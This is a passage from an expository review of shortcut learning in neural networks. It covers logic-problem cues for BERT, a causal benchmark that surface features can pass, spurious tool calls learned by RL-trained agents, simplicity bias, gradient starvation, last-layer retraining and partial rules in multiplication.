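| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

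Training on both kinds of problem gave nearly perfect scores on both, but a small change to the sampling brought accuracy on the longest problems back down to near chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That is right if learning to reason means learning a procedure that works on every problem in the space. But the BERT trained on rules-first problems was over 99% accurate on labels-first problems of up to two steps, so what it had learned carried over to short proofs.

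### Cues that belong to the task

BERT could do well on its own kind of problem because simple statistics of a problem say a lot about the answer. The number of rules is one of them. Adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable, but it can never make a provable query unprovable, because every step of the old proof still works. Now suppose that a program fixes the facts and the query and draws the rules one at a time at random. A problem with n + 1 rules is then a problem with n rules plus one more, so

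P(provable | n + 1 rules) ≥ P(provable | n rules).

This correlation follows from what a proof is, not from careless crowd work, and it will appear in any collection whose maker does not deliberately cancel it. Among the rules-first problems, about half of those with 38 rules were provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80. Other ways of sampling produce a correlation in the same direction, but its strength varies, so a model whose guesses are fitted to one collection will make errors on another. The number of facts is a similar cue, as is the average number of conditions per rule, since a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

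Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the first cue, the number of rules, by discarding problems until half of those with each number of rules were provable. They did this only up to 80 rules, which already required generating ten times as many problems as they kept. On six-step problems, the BERT trained on ordinary rules-first data scored 88.3% on the balanced set, down from 95.5%, so it had been using the number of rules or something closely tied to it. A BERT trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, up from 57.3%. Removing one cue helped, but most of the failure remained. Zhang and colleagues infer that other cues explain the rest, but they do not show it.

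Balancing several cues at once soon requires generating many more problems than one keeps. If a share p of the problems with some combination of features is provable, only 1 − p are unprovable, so keeping N such problems, half of them unprovable, means generating N / (2(1 − p)). Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were provable, so one has to generate about 5.5 times as many as one keeps. Holding the average number of conditions within a narrow range as well raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises them to 99.1% and about 56. These are only three cues, and Zhang and colleagues think the total number may be unlimited.

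### Balanced cues and deeper networks

This makes a cue-free training set impractical, but one may not be necessary. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on rules-first problems of up to six steps and tested them on labels-first problems. They paired each problem with a near-copy that had the opposite answer, rather than discarding problems. For instance, their program might make a provable query unprovable by replacing a rule that the proof needs with one that has the same conclusion but conditions that don't complete a proof. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and provability fell from 0.28 to 0.02. Other cues weakened but remained. For example, the correlation between the number of rules that conclude the query and provability fell from 0.49 to 0.13.

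They also let every token of the problem draw on the whole problem, not only on earlier tokens. And they trained the network on two tasks at once, answering directly and answering after writing out intermediate reasoning steps (chain of thought). The direct answer could not use the written steps, so any benefit from them had to come through the parameters that the two tasks share.

An eight-layer network with none of these changes answered 56.8% of the labels-first problems correctly when it had to answer directly. Balancing alone raised this only to 58.2%, while all three changes together raised it to 85.7%. Balancing alone also cut accuracy on the network's own rules-first problems from 87.9% to 55.7%, apparently because the network could not learn another way to solve them without the cues. In a separate comparison that kept the number of training examples equal and averaged three runs,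 adding balancing to the other two changes raised accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1%. Balancing therefore helped only when the network had another way to learn the task.

The table shows results on labels-first problems as Vompa and Tammet added layers. All figures are percentages, and the networks had all three changes except in the third column.

| Layers | Direct answer, up to 6 steps | The same, trained without written steps | Direct answer, 7–12 steps | Written steps, 7–12 steps |
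|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 53.9 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 61.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | not tested | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | not tested | 93.2 | 98.3 |

More layers helped only the networks that had also learned from written steps. Adding attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side, helped less. Networks with eight layers and up to four times as many heads never passed 93.0% accuracy on problems of up to six steps. Vompa and Tammet can't fully explain why so many layers were needed, since forward chaining should take about one layer per step. On proofs longer than any in training, writing out the steps still worked better than answering directly.

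These results limit the pessimistic reading of Zhang and colleagues. A network trained on one kind of problem can reach essentially perfect accuracy on another kind without writing out steps at test time, even if its training set contains cues. But this network had more help than BERT, because its training included complete proofs and its input marked each token as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. Vompa and Tammet found that general-purpose open models with about 30 billion parameters were near chance on labels-first problems of two or more steps when they answered directly, although one of them, Qwen 3, exceeded 90% accuracy with written steps.

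### A causal benchmark that simple features can pass

Generated problems are now a popular way to test leading models, because a model cannot have memorised questions that did not exist when it was trained. But it can still learn patterns in the generator's questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, examined CLadder, a program that writes yes/no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether an action would make an outcome more likely. For one common type of question, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. A random forest, a simple model that combines the votes of many decision trees, averaged 87% using only surface features of the text.

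Leading models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of which variables influence which, five such models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities that the answer depends on, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. The deletions don't establish that, since a model could learn to compare two probabilities without having seen the benchmark. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from a different team, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. If the models had been using the same surface features as the forest, they should have done better than chance there too. The experiments do establish that a high CLadder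 score is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

### Tools called on cue

A shortcut can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents, language models that can call tools such as a web search or a Python interpreter. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer, whichever tools it used. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions that benefit from a search, and half were mathematics problems that benefit from Python.

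In one training run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The tag carried no information about whether a search was needed. When Yang and colleagues added it to school mathematics problems, the model's search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems, the rate rose from 2.7% to 22.6%. The tag made almost no difference to a model trained without it.

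A test that looked only at final answers could easily miss this, because the model could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. It got 83.0% of the school problems right with the tag and 84.4% without it. The drop was larger with another cue, an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. After training in which the factual questions came with this instruction, accuracy on school problems was 93.4% without it and 81.6% with it.

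The reverse experiment produced no comparable shortcut. Yang and colleagues put tags that looked like Python code on the mathematics problems in training, then tested them on factual questions. The tags raised the use of Python by about five points at most, and by similar amounts in models that had never seen them in training. During training, the model had become much better at factual questions but hardly any better at mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the Python tags went on the factual questions instead, they raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. The explanation based on competence is plausible, but it rests on two tasks and a single 30-step training run for each cue.

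The shortcut also depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with search questions. With the "answer" instruction, it appeared when at least 80% of the training examples with the cue were search questions, but not at 70%.

Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by rewarding the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, classified each call as necessary or unnecessary, and the penalty for each unnecessary call was half the reward for a right answer. The search rate on mathematics problems with the cue fell to 0.3% or less, with no loss of accuracy. But Yang and colleagues report the effect of this penalty only on mathematics problems, where a search was never needed. The model may have learned to recognize when a search is necessary, or it may just have learned not to search on mathematics problems.

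## Why training favours the shortcut

In most of the cases so far, a shortcut and the intended solution both fitted the training data well, and the network relied on the shortcut. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer. It is hard to say which feature of a photograph is simplest, so for *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which they knew exactly which feature was simplest.

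### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Each example was a list of numbers belonging to one of two classes. The first number, the simple feature, was positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single cut at zero separated them. Every other number was a complex feature, whose values fell into five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. Any one feature was enough to predict the class perfectly.

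To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values drawn at random from the data, which breaks the feature's link with the class and leaves everything else unchanged. Randomising the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while randomising all the complex features at once changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the complex features could be learned.

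The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone.

When two features both predict the class perfectly, a network that relies on the simpler one loses no accuracy on test data from the same distribution. But Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature noisy, so that it could give the right class at most 95% of the time, while each complex feature still gave it every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored over 98% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of using a complex feature.

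Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a small network and one special kind of data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to a wider family of data whose features vary independently within each class. If a single threshold on one feature separates the classes, and some technical conditions hold, an extremely wide network with one hidden layer learns to use only that feature, no matter how many complex features are also present.

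These results depend on a definition of "simple" that suits lists of numbers. It is less clear what the bias favours in natural data. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how networks change during training, points out that the bias may actually favour patterns that occur often, which in nature happen to be simple.

### How one feature starves another

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, offer a mechanism. For a task with two classes, the usual loss on one example is

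loss = log(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the margin: the network's output, with the sign flipped if the right answer is the negative class. The margin is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. The slope of this loss is −1/(1 + e^z), so the example's influence on the next adjustment of the parameters is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z). This learning signal is 0.5 when z = 0, 0.12 when z = 2 and 0.007 when z = 5. Once one feature has produced a large margin, there is little signal left from which to learn another.

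Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of two features that both always point to the right class, and the first feature is three times as large as the second. Each weight grows in proportion to the size of its feature, and each feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its size. If the weights start at zero, the first feature therefore contributes nine times as much as the second. When the margin reaches 5, the first has contributed 4.5 and the second 0.5. In the same training time, the second feature alone would have produced a margin of about 2.6. The two features were equally reliable, but the first removed most of the error that would have increased the second's weight.

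Pezeshki and colleagues analyse two interacting features in a very wide network whose parameters barely move during training. They prove that strengthening the first feature weakens the trained network's response to the second.

They also tried to prevent starvation by adding a penalty for large outputs, which keeps the margin from growing so large that the training signal disappears. They tested this on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum expected accuracy given the random errors in the labels. The network still used colour when no other cue was available, but it had also learned the shapes. This fits the theory, although they chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, which inflates the result.

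Gradient starvation is probably only part of the explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that optimisers that don't use gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because far more parameter settings produce simple rules than complex ones. The choice of gradient method also matters. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), ordinary gradient descent in a simplified linear network learns the strongest patterns first, one after another, while an idealised version of the newer Muon optimiser learns them all at the same speed. This removes that form of simplicity bias but may also lead a network to pick up more spurious features.

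Starvation also occurs within a single answer, but not between the digits of a product that a network writes one digit at a time. Each digit has its own loss, so getting the easy last digit right does not remove the training signal for the middle ones, and their difficulty needs another explanation.

### Features that a network encodes but underuses

Starvation is often incomplete. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned better features too. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting land birds and water birds onto pictures of land or water. In the standard version, only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the wrong background.

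Researchers usually score such tests separately for each combination of right answer and misleading cue, such as water birds on land. Each combination is called a group, and worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on its worst group. A network trained on pictures of which 5% were exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained without any exceptions went from 38.4% to 94%. Both had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but the background could still lead them to the wrong answer.

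The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained on a small set in which every group was equally common, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the change.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
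|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue is usually right.

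All four networks had been pretrained, so they may have had the useful features before they were trained on data with the misleading cue. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained new networks on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the upper digit matched the class in every training picture, the networks relied entirely on that digit. A new last layer could still identify the lower picture well when that picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the upper digit was wrong in just 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could also identify the cars and trucks, almost as accurately as a network trained on them alone.

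### Where the two accounts conflict

Shah and colleagues tested the network's output, while Kirichenko and colleagues tested what its inner layers encode. The two sets of results are compatible, because even a feature that the earlier layers compute perfectly has no effect on the output if the last layer gives it no weight. The disagreement is about how far starvation extends. Pezeshki and colleagues describe predictive features that the network fails to learn, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the weights that the last layer gives to features the network has already learned.

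The formula for the learning signal suggests when each account is right. If the shortcut points to the wrong class with a margin of −5, the signal from that example is 0.993, about 150 times the signal at +5. A few exceptions can therefore keep the network learning the intended feature, unless it memorises them. If there are no exceptions and the shortcut is much easier to learn than the intended feature, as with digits and trucks, little signal is left. Ordinary data nearly always contains some exceptions, so the more hopeful account probably applies to most practical cases.

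Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, examined an intermediate case, in which a digit added to each photograph narrowed the answer from four classes to two. In training, one digit always came with cars or cats and another with trucks or dogs, so the network needed the photograph to choose between the remaining two classes. In the test, any digit could come with any photograph. When a dog appeared with the digit for cars and cats, the network called it a cat 99% of the time. It had learned to tell animals from vehicles, which the digit could not do, but used the digit to choose between cat and dog. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, compared with 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Some of the information about cats and dogs was therefore either missing from the features that reached the last layer or not in a form that a weighted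 sum could use.

Even the case of perfect correlation is open to dispute. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digits stacked on photographs of cars and trucks and reports that the trained networks' strongest components do respond to the photographs.

The last layer explains only part of the texture preference in the elephant-cat experiment. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures, the network's shape share rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, still far below the 81% reached by the network trained on those pictures from the start.

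### What balanced groups add

Retraining the last layer on balanced data changes both the parameters being trained and the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two changes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier work had found gains even when the retraining data seemed as unbalanced as the original data. But when Hill and colleagues gave the original and retraining data the same group balance, retraining the last layer was no better than standard training. When the retraining data was better balanced, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Some methods that appear to need no group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

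As with the mirrored argument problems, balancing the data makes the background useless for predicting the label, so a last layer that gives it weight makes more errors.

One could also train the whole network on balanced data, but this can mean throwing most of the data away. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 training pictures, so a balanced subset of the four groups can have at most 224. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training on a balanced subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9% for retraining the last layer. Another method, Group DRO, keeps all the data and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. It scored 91.4% and did slightly better than last-layer retraining on two of the other three tasks, but it needs a group label for every training example. Last-layer retraining is therefore useful mainly because it takes little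 compute and needs few group labels.

Explicit balancing requires someone to have identified the cue. The logic problems in the previous section showed that it also becomes harder as the number of cues grows.

### How much data, and which examples are missing

More training data can move a network from a simple feature to a complex one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating learning as compression, where the total to minimise is the length of the rule's description plus the length of the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. If a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves a tenth of a bit of corrections per example, it gives the shorter total beyond 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. But when a shortcut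 is perfect on the training data, a complex rule can't save any corrections, so by this reasoning more data of the same kind would never dislodge the shortcut.

In that case, the data has to include different examples. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) shows how combinations missing from the training data can create a shortcut. The paper analyses kernel models, which behave like networks in which training adjusts only the last layer.

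In one task, each example has a context and two features, and each feature indicates category 1 or 2. In context A the first feature gives the right answer, and in context B the second one does. The training set leaves out every example in which the first feature indicates 2 and the second indicates 1. Three kinds of example remain: both features indicate 1, both indicate 2, or the first indicates 1 and the second 2. In context A the right answers for these are 1, 2 and 1, and in context B they are 1, 2 and 2. A model that looks only at the context, answering 1 in A and 2 in B, is therefore right two thirds of the time in training but always wrong on the missing examples.

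The kernel models got either all of the missing examples right or none of them, depending on how their inner layers represented combinations. The models that failed used the context and memorised the third of the training data that it didn't predict. Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three kinds of image network on picture versions of the task, and all three did worse than chance on the missing examples. When the training set included five of the nine combinations of feature values that had been missing, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and all three did better than chance.

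A second problem, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak, needs no misleading cue. A model learns to add the hidden values of two items, and the training set includes every pair that contains at least one of p chosen items. The model can store a value for each item, which helps with new pairs, or a value for each pair, which doesn't. Gradient descent favours many small weights over a few large ones, so the model does some of both. If the hidden values average zero, both overall and among the chosen items, its answer to a new pair with values v₁ and v₂ is m(v₁ + v₂), where

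m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S, which is at most 1/2, measures how strongly the inner layers represent single items rather than whole pairs. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model adds 3 and 3 and gets 4. With p = 4, it gets about 5.3. Networks that added digits shown in images also gave answers too small by a roughly constant factor, and more training pairs reduced the error. The theory does not predict the size of the error in these networks, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test it on large language models.

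### When noise makes the simpler rule better

Noise in the training inputs can make a simpler rule score higher than the true one. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if three random bits are all 1, which happens in one case in eight. Before the network sees the bits, noise flips each one with 25% probability. If the network sees three 1s, there is only a 42% chance (0.75³) that the original bits were all 1, so "no" is the better guess. Always answering "no" is right 87.5% of the time on the noisy data, while applying the true rule to the noisy bits is right about 85.5% of the time. On clean inputs, the true rule makes no mistakes, but always answering "no" misses every "yes".

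*Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies what transformers learn from noisy data. It measures a function's complexity by its sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Always answering "no" has a sensitivity of 0, while parity, which asks whether the number of 1s among k bits is odd, has a sensitivity of k. Transformers trained on noisy bits learned parity and majority votes among an odd number of bits. These functions are unusual because the true rule is also the best rule for noisy data. On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, the transformers typically failed on clean inputs while scoring close to the best possible on noisy ones.

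That failure alone does not show a simplicity bias, since any learner that minimises the loss on noisy data will tend towards the rule that scores best there. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which the true rule and a much less sensitive one scored almost equally well on noisy data, and the transformers learned the less sensitive rule. Transformers could learn the true rule when the training objective included a reward for sensitivity, but only if the reward had about the right strength. LSTMs, an older kind of network with a weaker preference for simple functions, failed to learn the true rule because they overfitted the training data.

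These effects appear only with a lot of noise, probably more than most natural data has, and the experiments flipped random bits independently. The results are therefore only weak evidence about errors in the text that language models learn from.

### Using the same layer repeatedly

A network's design also affects which rule is easy to learn. BERT has separate parameters for each layer, while its variant ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so it applies one operation repeatedly, like a loop in a program. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compares the two on chains of simple steps. In an equivalent problem, a is +1, b is the opposite of a, c is the same as b, and so on. The statements are shuffled, and the model has to give the value of every variable.

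After training on chains of four, BERT and ALBERT were both 100% accurate on the first four variables. On the fifth and sixth variables of longer chains, BERT was at about chance, while ALBERT still did well. Redman and colleagues looked at where attention took information from in smaller versions of the models. In ALBERT, each statement drew mainly on the one before it in the chain, as a step-by-step solution would. In BERT's later layers, all the statements drew on a single token in the first statement. These patterns are suggestive, but Redman and colleagues did not test whether altering them changed the answers.

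ALBERT also has far fewer parameters, which might have forced it to learn a more general rule. The team that devised the task had tested this with a thinner BERT that had about as many parameters as ALBERT. It could not learn even the chains it trained on, so the test gives little evidence of how a small BERT would generalise if it did learn them. Redman and colleagues provided better evidence by training a range of smaller BERTs, none of which generalised as well as the full ALBERT.

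The shortcut could also persist after the training data stopped favouring it. Redman and colleagues trained the small models on one set of operations, then on chains that combined those operations with others. ALBERT ended up about as accurate as an ALBERT trained on the full mixture from the start. BERT remained less accurate than a BERT trained that way, even though its last round of training used the full mixture.

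## Partly correct products: which digits can be predicted without multiplying

When a model multiplies two long numbers, partial rules can give it some digits of the product while it gets the others wrong. The shortcuts in the previous sections supplied a whole answer, such as a category or a choice between two options. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) noticed that when GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a wrong product, its first and last digits were often right. They suspected that the models could guess these digits without doing the whole multiplication.

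One example is 7,312 × 4,905 = 35,865,360. The factors end in 2 and 5, and 2 × 5 = 10, so the product must end in 0 whatever the other digits are. The factors begin with 73 and 49, which puts the product between 7,300 × 4,900 = 35,770,000 and 7,400 × 5,000 = 37,000,000, so it must begin with 3.

The thousands digit, 5, takes much more work. Long multiplication adds the four digit products that belong in the thousands column, 7×5 + 3×0 + 1×9 + 2×4 = 52. Adding the 3 carried from the hundreds column gives 55, so the thousands digit is 5 and the other 5 is carried to the next column. The carried 3 depends on six more digit products in the lower columns. No rule that uses only two or three digits of the factors can find the thousands digit reliably.

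### Measuring what a few digits reveal

Dziri and colleagues measured how much a few input digits reveal about one output digit. The measure starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity Y in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of each possible value y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a digit that is equally likely to be any of the ten has log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Relative information gain is the fraction of the uncertainty that X removes:

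(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y).

It is 0 if X reveals nothing about Y and 1 if X determines Y.

Let Y be the last digit of a product, and suppose the last digit of each factor is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. Of the 100 combinations, 27 give a product ending in 0 and 9 give one ending in 5. Each of 2, 4, 6 and 8 comes up 12 times, and each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 only 4 times. The entropy of Y, H(Y), is therefore about 3.03 bits. The table shows how much uncertainty about Y remains when one factor's last digit is known.

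| Last digit of one factor | Probability | Possible last digits of the product | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 0.4 | All ten, equally likely | 3.32 bits |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 0.4 | The five even digits, equally likely | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 or 5, equally likely | 1 bit |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The average remaining uncertainty is 2.36 bits, so the relative information gain is (3.03 − 2.36)/3.03, or about 0.22. The other factor's last digit alone also gives 0.22. Both digits together leave no uncertainty, so their joint gain is 1, far more than the sum of the separate gains (0.44).

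An appendix to the paper gives these values for products of two four-digit numbers:

| Known digits of the factors | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one | Last | 0.223 |
| Last digits of both | Last | 1.000 |
| Last digits of both | Second to last | 0.101 |
| First digit of one | First | 0.199 |
| First digits of both | First | 0.793 |
| First digits of both | Second | 0.088 |

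The appendix lists only gains above 0.01, and none of the four middle digits of the product appear in it. The values hardly change for factors of three or five digits. Dziri and colleagues write every product of two four-digit numbers with eight digits, so the first digit is 0 when the product has only seven. Part of the 0.793 therefore reflects whether the product has seven or eight digits.

### What the models got right

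From these values, Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn to get the first one or two digits of a product from the first one or two digits of the factors, and the last one or two digits from the factors' last one or two. When they scored parts of the answers separately, the models did much better on the first digits, the last digits, the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros than on whole products. GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers entirely right, and almost none of the longest ones. The pattern was the same when the prompt included worked examples, and in a GPT-3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned to write out its steps.

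Comparing accuracy on single digits with accuracy on whole products gives only weak evidence, though. Accuracy on one digit can never be lower than exact-match accuracy, because an exact match requires every digit to be right. A model that independently got each of eight digits right 90% of the time would get only 43% of products exactly right, even though no digit was easier than another. The prediction to test is that the first and last digits are easier than the middle ones.

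In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 6,480 to 64,800 products of numbers with three to five digits. Accuracy was above 95% on the first and last digits but fell to about 10% in the middle, most markedly for longer products. Random guessing also gets about 10% of digits right, so the models had learned almost nothing useful about those middle digits.

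Deng and colleagues conclude that language models learn a series of increasingly complex shortcuts rather than a procedure for multiplying. The near-random accuracy on the middle digits is better evidence for this than the U-shaped accuracy curve. A model that did long multiplication with occasional slips would get much more than 10% of the middle digits right, but it would also be most accurate on the first and last digits, so the curve alone does not establish the conclusion. If such a model carried 4 instead of 5 out of the thousands column in the example above, its answer would be 35,855,360, which is wrong only in the ten-thousands digit.

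Some models do make errors that look like slips. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined how leading models add long numbers. In most wrong answers, the model had either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong in a column whose digits added up to 9 or 10. These two errors accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Dziri and colleagues also tested their measure on a task without carries. Given a list of numbers from −5 to 5, the model must choose numbers with the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. In the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. In a list of ten, the value of the first number removes 69% of the uncertainty about whether to choose it, and the value of the last removes 61%. Each value in between removes 44% to 52%. As predicted, the models made the fewest mistakes on the first number. GPT-4 also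 did relatively well on the last one, while GPT-3's lists were often too short to check this.

### Why "spurious" is the wrong word

Dziri and colleagues call the link between the first digits of the factors and the first digit of the product spurious. That term suits the link between a hospital and pneumonia, but not the last-digit rule. The rule is always true and is the first step of long multiplication, so a model that uses it is doing part of the intended computation.

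The first-digit rule is only statistical, but it has a basis in arithmetic. If two four-digit factors begin with 7 and 4, their product always lies between 28 million and 40 million, so it begins with 2 or 3. How often it begins with each depends on how the examples were chosen. Knowing more leading digits of the factors is usually enough to determine the product's first digit, but not always. For example, 7,312 × 4,102 = 29,993,824, while 7,312 × 4,103 = 30,001,136, so the first digit of the product depends on the last digit of a factor. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) gives a more extreme case, in which the squares of two consecutive 20-digit numbers begin with 9 and 1.

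Both rules become misleading only when someone takes the digits they produce as evidence of multiplication.

### A rule can be available and go unused

Relative information gain is a property of the data, so it may not match what a model finds easy. Gambardella and colleagues found that Llama 2 and Mistral gave more probability to the right first digit than to the right last digit, even though the last digit has a perfect score and the first a lower one. They gave each model two solved examples but did not train it on multiplication, and they ran it many times with random parts of the network switched off. The table shows the average probability of the right digit over ten products of two five-digit numbers.

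| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with the earlier digits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues think the models find the first digit by rounding. For example, to get the first digit of 592 × 392 = 232,064, a model could calculate 600 × 400 = 240,000 and write the 2.

Supplying the correct earlier digits greatly raised the probability of a correct last digit, though it should make no difference to a model that works out the last digit from the last digits of the factors. One possible reason is that a model writing from left to right also has to recognise when it has reached the last place. For 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the answer before writing the sixth and last digit. Deng and colleagues trained models on thousands of products, and these got the last digit right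 over 95% of the time. So training can teach a model to use the last-digit rule, but a model won't necessarily use the rule just because it is simple and exact.

A model can also learn a partial rule that narrows down a digit without determining it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest being three digits by four. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, but in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one. Random wrong digits would match in parity 44.4% of the time.

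One would expect this if the model had learned part of the rule for the tens digit. Whether that digit is odd or even depends only on the last digits of the factors and on whether their tens digits are odd or even. In the example, 12 × 5 = 60 is enough to show that the tens digit of 35,865,360 is even. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the model to check whether it worked this way. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which got most of the problems wrong. In the two highest columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, as they would be after a carrying mistake.

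### Which digits a transformer learns first

If training favours partial rules that are easy to find, a model should learn some digits earlier than others. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked when small transformers, most with about 10 million parameters, learned each digit of the sum of four numbers between 0 and 999. A person adding on paper starts with the units, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The transformers learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. They learned the digits in the same order even when they had to write the units first, although that format should suit the paper method.

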